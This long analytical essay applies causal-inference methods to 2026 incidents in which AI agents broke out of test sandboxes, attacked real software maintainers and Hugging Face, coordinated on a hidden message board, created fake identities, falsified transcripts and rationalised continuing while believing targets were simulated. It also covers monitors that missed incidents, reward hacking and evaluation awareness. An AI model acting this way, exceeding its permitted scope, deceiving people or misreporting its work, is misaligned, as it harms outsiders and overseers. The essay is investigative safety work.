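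If the link is entirely causal, replacing those 198 tasks with solvable ones would have cut the number of tasks discussed by about 91 percent. The reduction might have been larger, because some agents with solvable tasks may have joined only after finding a busy board. Unsolvable tasks would then fit the definition of a shared cause very well.

But agents with unsolvable tasks also run for longer. OpenAI's models rarely gave up, and an agent that keeps working has more time to probe its surroundings and come across the board. Another invented example shows how much this could matter:

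| | Unsolvable task | Solvable task |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs: joined the board | 450 of 900 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Short runs: joined the board | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| All runs: joined the board | 451 of 1,000 (45%) | 59 of 1,000 (6%) |

Overall, agents with unsolvable tasks join almost eight times as often as agents with solvable tasks, but among runs of the same length, the kind of task makes no difference.

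The conclusion to draw from such a table depends on why the runs were long. If the developer happened to give larger budgets to agents with unsolvable tasks, run length is a confounder, and replacing the tasks would achieve nothing while the budgets stayed the same. If the agents ran longer because they couldn't finish, the long run is a step between the task and the board, and replacing the tasks would prevent most of the trouble. Comparing only runs of equal length would correct a mistake in the first case but hide a real effect in the second. The table looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know how the developer set up the runs.

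In 1959, during the dispute over smoking, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues pointed out that a confounder can explain the whole of a rate ratio only if it is at least that many times as common in the exposed group as in the unexposed group. To explain the whole ratio here, a generous budget would have to be at least 47 times as common among unsolvable tasks as among solvable ones. That is hard to believe of a budget fixed in advance, but much easier to believe of the time agents actually spent, since an agent stops once it solves its task.

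OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy, to measure the most its models could do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) and eventually take part in the message board.

Comparing effort levels comes closer to an experiment than comparing tasks does. OpenAI set the effort level, so task difficulty can't have determined it, provided each level had the same mix of tasks. Timing could still distort the result. The board grew busier over several days, so if the high-effort runs came late, those agents would have found more messages to read regardless of their effort level. Randomising the order of the runs would remove that problem.

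The training records suggest an earlier cause. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack increasingly probed and exploited its environment during one of its training runs. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with an "updated" time of noon on April 22, 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored until it discovered that its browser had full control of the machine. It used this to give itself administrator rights and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

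A rise in a behaviour during training does not by itself show that training rewarded it, because a model improves at many things at once. A model may probe more because training rewarded probing, or because it has become good enough at hacking for probing to work. The result also depends on which outcome is counted. Serious unauthorised communication between agents rose during training, but the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, so someone who counted every unauthorised message would have missed the increase.

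The method from the goblin investigation would help separate these explanations. For each training task, OpenAI could compare the scores of attempts that probed the environment with those of attempts that didn't. On a task like the one with the post, an honest attempt could hardly succeed, so the attempts that probed would probably score much higher. OpenAI has published examples of rewarded probing but no figure comparable to the 76.2 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the training, either. METR's independent review (2026) covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier incidents in training.

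Some of the tasks on the board, however, were solvable. And on May 13, during training, an agent with internet access couldn't find a file it needed and searched Hugging Face with a user's access token that was already publicly exposed. So neither an unsolvable ExploitGym task nor a blocked connection is necessary for an agent to overstep.

### Runs and actions at AISI

In the AISI incident, the suspected cause is the model. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two of which were by GPT-5.6 Sol and occurred in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected runs for Mythos 5.

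| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 had 35 percent of the runs. If each of the 19 actions had been equally likely to fall in any run, the chance that 17 or more would fall in Mythos 5's runs would have been about 1 in 660,000. But most of the actions belong to one agent's campaign, so they are not independent, and this figure greatly overstates the evidence for a link to Mythos 5.

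Counting runs is better. If the ten affected runs had been a random selection from the 122, the chance that nine or more would be Mythos 5's is

[C(43, 9) × 79 + C(43, 10)] / C(122, 10) = 0.00034,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and 79 is the number of runs with other models. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. The result is about 1 in 3,000. AISI wasn't testing a prior suspicion of Mythos 5, and any of the seven models could have turned out worst, so it is fair to multiply by seven, which gives about 1 in 420.

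The runs aren't fully independent either. Suppose that some of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Leaving them out weakens the result quickly:

| Affected Mythos 5 runs that remain | Chance of a result this lopsided |
|---|---|
| 9 of 43 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 of 39 | 1 in 68 |
| 3 of 37 | 1 in 11 |

These figures have not yet been multiplied by seven. So the evidence from the original runs ranges from strong to unimpressive, depending on how many agents went wrong on their own. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol alone is less striking to begin with, at about 1 in 58 for all nine runs.

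The comparison may also be confounded. AISI used two test networks, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, the prompt might explain part of its record. It can't explain all of it, because AISI found that in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

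AISI later removed this problem by giving different models the same tasks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident and also placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains a piece of software.

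| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Mythos 5 made such attempts about nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original runs, it had overstepped about seven times as often. The two measures don't capture quite the same behavior, but the similar ratios make it much harder to attribute the original difference to chance or to an unlucky share of the tasks.

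Models given the same tasks can still differ in whether they realise that they are in a test. In 2 percent of its runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. Anthropic's newer models did so far more often, and a model that suspects such a test has a reason to behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 percent may be higher or lower than its rate would be on a real network.

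A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, the reasons in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5's were mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Both models have rates close to zero, but if the attack were easier, GPT-5.5's rate might rise while Opus 5's stayed the same. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text before the end, so its 8 percent rate may be too low.

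### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 Bradford Hill set out nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal: its strength, consistency, specificity, order in time, gradient (whether more exposure brings more of the effect), plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, support from experiments, and analogy with known causes. He wrote that none of them proves causation and none is indispensable. But a cause does have to come before its effect.

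The strength of the association supports all three suspected causes, because modest confounding could not easily produce rate ratios of 78, 47 and about 16 (for Mythos 5 against the other six models together). The evidence that the cause came before the effect is clearest for the unsolvable tasks, which were part of ExploitGym before any agent wrote about them. It is less clear for the goblins, because OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 and doesn't say when it introduced the Nerdy reward.

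Participation rose with reasoning effort, which supports the unsolvable tasks as the suspected cause, although this is a gradient in effort and not in difficulty. For Mythos 5, the best argument is that the original and simulated runs were consistent, but the same institute ran both. Specificity gives some support to OpenAI's account of the goblins. The habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as expected if the reward favoured whimsical creatures in general, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

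For AI agents, experiments deserve the most weight and plausibility and analogy deserve little, because people can think of a plausible story for almost anything a language model does. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and saw mentions fall, but it hasn't reported the equivalent test for the message board. That test would run ExploitGym in sealed environments with and without the 198 unsolved tasks, at the same levels of effort. A third group of agents could have the unsolved tasks and an accepted way to report that a task can't be done. OpenAI discusses the problem under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". If agents use the board because they lack such an exit, the third group should stay off it even though its tasks are just as impossible.

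## Reading transcripts and re-running incidents

Comparing many runs can show that agents misbehave more often under some condition, but it can't explain why one agent went ahead when it could have stopped. To find that out, investigators read the transcript. An agent usually writes down its reasons as it works, which gives investigators an advantage over people who investigate hospital errors, but they still have to decide how much to believe those reasons.

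### What a model's reasoning can show

When Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures in July 2026, it relied on Claude's repeated statements that its targets were part of a simulation. The company took them to reflect what Claude believed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported this belief as fact, saying that Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation". AISI was more careful about its own incident. In an August passage that Willison quotes, AISI wrote that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people.

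In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing) and recklessness (continuing to try to finish the task even when this could do harm). This matters for prevention because clearer evidence can correct an honest mistake about the environment, but a model that reasons its way to permission to continue may explain that evidence away.

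Mythos 5 did this repeatedly. When it encountered bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this looked like the real internet. One step later, it acknowledged that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then wrote that it was fairly confident the site was simulated. When outside security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

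Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way after only three of its actions, or about 1 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model ignored the question after 27 percent of its actions. But even when those actions are excluded, it chose "real" less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, at 66 percent for the copies and 31 percent in the original transcript.

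Anthropic also cut the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this in about 88 percent of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15 percent, and it later fell to nearly zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent when it was told the operators wouldn't read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 percent of the time.

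These answers are poor evidence of what the model believed at any one moment, because small changes in the wording of a question changed them too. The contradictions are more informative, because if a model gives incompatible answers about the same situation, at least one of them is inaccurate.

Järviniemi and colleagues examined the quality of the arguments in AISI's incident. A human volunteer maintained the targeted software, and the researchers asked several models whether this maintainer was a real person. Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. If the file is equally likely under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it isn't evidence for either. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used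 them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its use of them.

All the invalid arguments the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. However, the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people are worse at spotting a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be true. A reviewer who didn't know whether the maintainer was real could check whether the errors are one-sided.

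### Looking inside the models

Interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a model as it runs, offer a check that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's internal state into a paragraph of English, and the template lens, which measures how closely that state resembles the one that usually comes before a particular word.

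In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated. For 44 of them, or 19 percent, the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real. The template lens detected traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text, although the model hadn't written any such words.

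Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive, and they are hard to interpret without a further comparison because autoencoders sometimes produce false statements. If they produced "this is real" just as often for a model that was correctly calling its environment simulated, the 19 percent would not be evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, but notes that the autoencoder may simply have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

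### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program worked, although stealing the test answers was the more obvious motive. Within hours of starting their message board, agents had found a general way to produce the correct flag for their tasks. They didn't use it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

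This conclusion also relies on what agents wrote, but it has better support than Mythos 5's statements about a simulation, because the agents' behaviour fits the belief. Some warned newcomers not to look at the correct flag for their own task, in case seeing it disqualified them. An agent trying only to get the answer would have no reason to give this warning. Mythos 5, by contrast, never systematically tested whether its internet was real. It also searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is an unlikely part of a hacking exercise.

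The motive affects which fix would have worked. Guarding the answers better would have helped little, since the agents already had them. Accurate information about the scoring might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would probably have cheated with the flags instead. The false belief about the scorer therefore contributed to the break-in but not to the cheating.

It also separates OpenAI's incident from Anthropic's. According to Anthropic, its models kept trying throughout to solve the exercises they were given, whereas most of OpenAI's agents on the board were trying to get a passing score on exercises that had no solution. Training that rewards success could cause both problems, but improving only the scoring programs would fix the second and leave the first.

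### Who reads the transcripts

A transcript can also be wrong about what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of them, always on a small scale. An investigator should therefore check the transcript's account of important actions against records the agent couldn't have altered, such as those of the organisation it attacked.

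Most investigators also can't read everything. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Anthropic used language models to grade most of its results and couldn't check every grade by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

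*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well models can assign blame for a failure. It was built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right 14.2 percent of the time. Current models probably do better than the older ones tested.

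A higher score would still show only that the models agree with human readers. The benchmark defines the decisive step by what would have happened after a correction, but the annotators judged this by reading transcripts. Human labels can be badly wrong, as Wang and colleagues found with the crashes of Magentic-One.

Anthropic's monitors provide more recent evidence that a model's written reasons can mislead an automated reader. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions when it had the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. With the internal research model, the written reasoning helped the monitor. It flagged nothing when it had only the actions and results, and it caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A developer could run the monitor with and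 without the reasoning and have a person review the cases where the results differ.

### How resampling works

Reading can suggest why an agent acted, but testing the suggestion requires changing something and running the agent again. Resampling does this in five steps:

1. Choose a moment in the transcript shortly before the harmful action, and delete everything after it.
2. Let the model continue from there many times without any edits, and count how often it takes the harmful action. This is the baseline.
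3. Change one thing the model can see, such as a line of output that makes the target look real.
4. Let the model continue from the edited transcript many times, and count again.
5. Compare the two rates.

The edit is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Everything before it stays the same, so the difficulty of the task or the length of the run can't explain a difference in the rates. When re-runs last for several steps, another model simulates the real systems' outputs so that the re-runs don't attack real companies.

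The baseline matters because a model doesn't always make the same choice in the same situation. In the original incident, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic re-ran that moment for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. Someone who read only the original transcript would probably overestimate how readily the model stops once it realises a target is real. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of doing so within 12 stretches (1 − 0.945^12 = 0.49). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

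Resampling starts the model with a history of earlier steps, some of them already harmful, so it is better at showing why an agent continues harmful behavior than why it began.

### What changed each model's behaviour

In re-runs with Mythos 5, Anthropic added signs that the target was real, such as genuine security certificates, just before the model committed to uploading its package. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. In one re-run, the model described the site as either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

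A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by the original route in every re-run, although in 22 percent of them the model looked for a simulated place to upload it.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also made the model stop, but less often as it took more steps. The model stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent after one further step of its own work, and in 40 percent after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun.

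The content of the internal research model's own reasoning strongly affected whether it backed off. The model backed off every time when Anthropic began its next thought with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the situation was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14 percent of the time, somewhat above the 5.5 percent baseline, so inserting a sentence may have had a small effect of its own.

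Opus 4.7 had written from the start that it was dealing with a real company. When Anthropic asked, the model usually maintained that it had permission to access the system, but when asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had none. So Anthropic tested signs of reality and signs of missing permission separately:

| What Anthropic added | Re-runs that only read from the real site | Re-runs that went further, such as changing data or scanning | Total |
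|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice in the site's output that access wasn't permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A firm instruction from the operator not to access it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per condition. If so, the fall from 33 re-runs to 11 after the notice is far too large to be chance. The result for the registration record is less certain, because a difference of two percentage points in samples of this size is compatible with a true effect of nearly 20 points in either direction. Signs of reality may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

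### Whether the replays point to one mechanism

The models' false belief that they were in a simulation is a poor candidate for the shared cause of Anthropic's incidents. If it had caused all of them, the models should have stopped once the belief weakened, but only the internal research model roughly did so. Mythos 5 wrote much more often that the target might be real and carried on at the same rate, and Opus 4.7 had never held the belief. The early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, didn't describe its environment as simulated in any of its reasoning, though it usually treated its targets as part of the exercise.

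A broader hypothesis is that each model wanted to continue and found whatever reason was available. Mythos 5 decided that the internet was fake, the internal research model decided that the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, and Opus 4.7 decided that a real company had agreed to take part. These different reasons for the same convenient conclusion look like rationalisation, but incident transcripts alone are weak evidence of it. They will always contain a reason for continuing, because an agent that had found a good reason to stop wouldn't have caused an incident. The replays are better evidence because they include the runs in which the model stopped.

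Of the mechanisms Anthropic tested, momentum is the strongest candidate for a shared cause, because the company found the same pattern in all three incidents it studied in depth. The finding still needs a control, because models may lose track of any instruction after several steps of other work. If they lost track of a harmless formatting instruction just as quickly, the cause would be a general weakness with long tasks, not a drive to complete them.

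Another possible shared cause is that the models had no acceptable way to give up. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from the point where the model's target had shut down, the model used the command within four steps every time. In its own incident, Opus 4.6 tried to abort its broken task, failed because of a configuration error, and tried seven more times. A working way to quit would probably have prevented at least these two incidents. Anthropic doesn't report the same test for Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, so it's unknown whether a way to quit would have helped in all four incidents.

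Anthropic also gave the same transcripts to nine models, which is a fairer comparison than giving each model different edits. The table shows how often some of them declined to go ahead at the next step:

| Whose transcript | The original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About 48% | About 82% |

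If all three situations tested a single trait, a model that did well in one should do fairly well in the others. Mythos 5.1 did, but Opus 5 always declined in one situation and almost never in another. Opus 5 apparently lacks whatever made Mythos 5 upload its package but shares some weakness with the internal research model. The original models' figures are low partly because Anthropic chose moments at which they had gone ahead, when they were probably unusually likely to do so.

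The replays fit several overlapping mechanisms better than a single one. The models seem to share a tendency to continue, but they differ in what stops them. A rule requiring agents to check whether a target is real would have done little to stop Opus 4.7, and a rule about permission might not have stopped Mythos 5 if it had thought everything was part of the game.

### Rebuilding the incidents from the start

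Because resampling begins in the middle of a transcript, Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which the models had to make every decision themselves. An automated auditor ran each exercise and simulated a realistic internet for it. The exercise based on the hacking incidents had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving someone, in 82 percent of runs of that exercise. Opus 5 did so in 31 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, and Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in 12 percent.

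In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it treated the infrastructure as real but claimed that the people it met were bots or actors. Everything was in fact simulated. The rates of harmful behaviour may exaggerate what the models would do to real people, both because the models did not treat the situation as fully real and because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

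The results still matter because in July Mythos 5 gave the same justification and was wrong. A model that does harm only when it thinks its surroundings are fake is safe only if it can tell when they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

The models ranked differently in Anthropic's other two exercises. One gave models software and data tasks that they couldn't finish without breaking out of a sandbox. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out most often, in 70 percent of runs, compared with 59 percent for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. The other exercise was a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in that included a message board. None of Anthropic's production models attacked, but researchers had also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack,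 and it attacked in 38 percent of runs.

The ordinary Opus 4.8 took the same exercise and never attacked, so the extra training very probably caused the attack in that last result. This shows that training a model to reward hack can produce such an attack, but OpenAI's model may have acquired the tendency differently. The exercise also used deliberately simple exploits.

### The October replays

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of AISI's incident. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes work by Järviniemi and colleagues, who wanted to know how much information Mythos 5 would need before it left the maintainer alone.

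Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed re-run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 re-runs. With so few re-runs, the true rate could be between about 4 and 30 percent.

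This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement completely stopped the original upload, but placement and timing could explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to the upload. AISI put its facts in a summary of past work, when the model was about to attack. Both results would be expected if models are more influenced by recent text and harder to stop once they have committed to an action.

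AISI gave the same half-finished attack to other models. Six of the seven it analysed, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 did not. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

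Yet GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever started such an attack in AISI's simulated challenges. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from the history a model inherits. A model may read a plan in its own summary as a decision that somebody has already approved. This would be a concern whenever one agent takes over another's work, regardless of who developed them.

Anthropic studied all nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, creating fake identities to submit its code. Dishonesty towards other people was not one of the two headings Anthropic had used for its own incidents in September, so the same model may need more than one diagnosis.

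AISI and Anthropic both concluded that Mythos 5 reasons in a biased way, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be. The teams shared and discussed their results while they worked. They also ran their simulations on versions of the same software, Petri, which Anthropic developed. Petri is what engineers call a coupling factor, because an unrealistic feature in it could distort both sets of results.

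A model may behave worse in a replay than in reality if it thinks its targets are fake, or better if it suspects an alignment test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

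### Searching the training for a cause

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and couldn't find a single root cause. The models hadn't been prepared for the tests in any unusual way. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, but the models had their usual safety training.

An automated classifier flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 percent late. In the most common form, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't detect a broken rule. Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic concludes that training wasn't directly encouraging biased reasoning. But the overall rate could fall even if some tasks rewarded it, as long as others discouraged it. A more direct test would compare the scores of attempts with and without biased reasoning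 on each task, as OpenAI did for its goblins.

In about one in 4,000 episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly with the excuse that nothing was real. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. In those tasks, the model was right that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain why Mythos 5 treated the internet as fake, but the company hasn't shown that changing the mock tasks removes the habit.

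The best causal evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with a few tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and one trained without them. The tasks rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was some weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without the tasks, a decision it now regrets.

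Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of alignment tasks. The copy's average score, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same midpoint, scored about 4.1. Since both branches started from the same model, differences in earlier training can't explain the gap. But Anthropic describes only one training run for each branch, and two runs can differ by chance. The released version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. If the other branch lacked it, the penalty might account for part of the gap, since it could discourage a model from asking whether a target is in scope.

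On Woodward's account, an omission can be a cause. If the missing tasks would have made Mythos 5 much less likely to attack, their absence contributed to its incidents, even though nobody knows where the biased reasoning began. A developer can therefore find a remedy without knowing the root cause.

But biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation. On the same scale, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 to 4.7, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 22 and 39 percent of runs of the rebuilt hacking exercise, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Greater ability may be another cause, since a model needs enough skill to complete an attack. AISI found that when Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't finish an attack, their main stated reason was practical obstacles.

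METR may be able to separate these explanations. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts, so one outside team can examine Mythos 5's conduct in both settings.

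## When models from different companies fail alike

METR's access to Mythos 5 in two settings may help explain that model's conduct, but models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems, and observers disagree about why.

### Four explanations of the summer

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. He told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly taken routes that looked useful but that their operators hadn't authorised. Because this has happened at several developers, he thinks it is probably more than a quirk of one company's training. The companies also have billions of dollars at stake in removing the behaviour and haven't managed to, so he infers that it is hard to remove.

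Companies also earn money from agents that don't give up, which weakens the argument from incentives. Anthropic left out the tasks that taught Mythos 5 to accept failure partly because its employees found the version trained without them more usable. The behaviour may remain, even if developers know how to reduce it, because they want the persistence that comes with it. Hobbhahn doesn't claim that the behaviour is inevitable, and considers the science too immature to tell.

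Ciaran Martin thinks people have lumped different failures together, though he blames missing monitoring for all of them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises people's decisions to build agents to find security holes and to put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell says, and talk of AI "going rogue" can hide those decisions.

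Mitchell's explanation works well for the hacking itself but less well for cases where nobody had asked for hacking. The OpenAI agent that tried to exploit a server on May 8 had been asked to complete a spreadsheet. On May 26, according to OpenAI, agents in a research workload unrelated to the July break-in found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to the wider internet. People still contributed to these events by setting tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended.

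Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is mainly about copies of one model. If something in a situation makes one copy misbehave, other copies in that situation are likely to misbehave too. Anderson says this can happen when agents pass ideas to each other, or when many agents work in an environment with a feature that triggers the same behavior in all of them. He admits that it is unclear how strongly the behavior spread at OpenAI. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually willing to join in.

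These four people mostly answer different questions. Martin explains why nobody stopped the agents, Mitchell why they were able to do damage, Hobbhahn why they took the opportunity, and Anderson why so many copies took it together. Anthropic accepts more than one of these answers. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed Anthropic's own incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and two problems with the model's alignment.

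Hobbhahn's and Mitchell's views lead to different predictions. The behaviour should also appear in ordinary work if it is a stubborn property of current models, as Hobbhahn holds, but it should be rare there if it mostly comes from asking models to hack, as Mitchell holds. Anthropic's sandbox exercises support Hobbhahn's view for older models such as Sonnet 4.6, which usually tried to break out even though nobody had asked it to hack. But Mythos 5.1 never tried, which makes the behaviour look less stubborn, and the exercises set impossible tasks, which aren't typical of ordinary work.

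### What four companies prove

After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". By late September, four companies had disclosed lapses. Sabin (2026) wrote in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed one.

The number of companies shows that the behaviour isn't confined to one developer's models, but it says very little about how strong the tendency is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four companies ran 20,000 tests with an open connection. If every model attacked a real system in 1 run in 5,000, the chance of at least one incident at a given company would be

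1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 = 98 percent,

and the chance that all four would have one is about 93 percent. If the models attacked in 1 run in 50, all four companies would be practically certain to have an incident. A list of companies therefore looks much the same whether the tendency is very rare or quite common, and whether the four rates are similar or differ a hundredfold.

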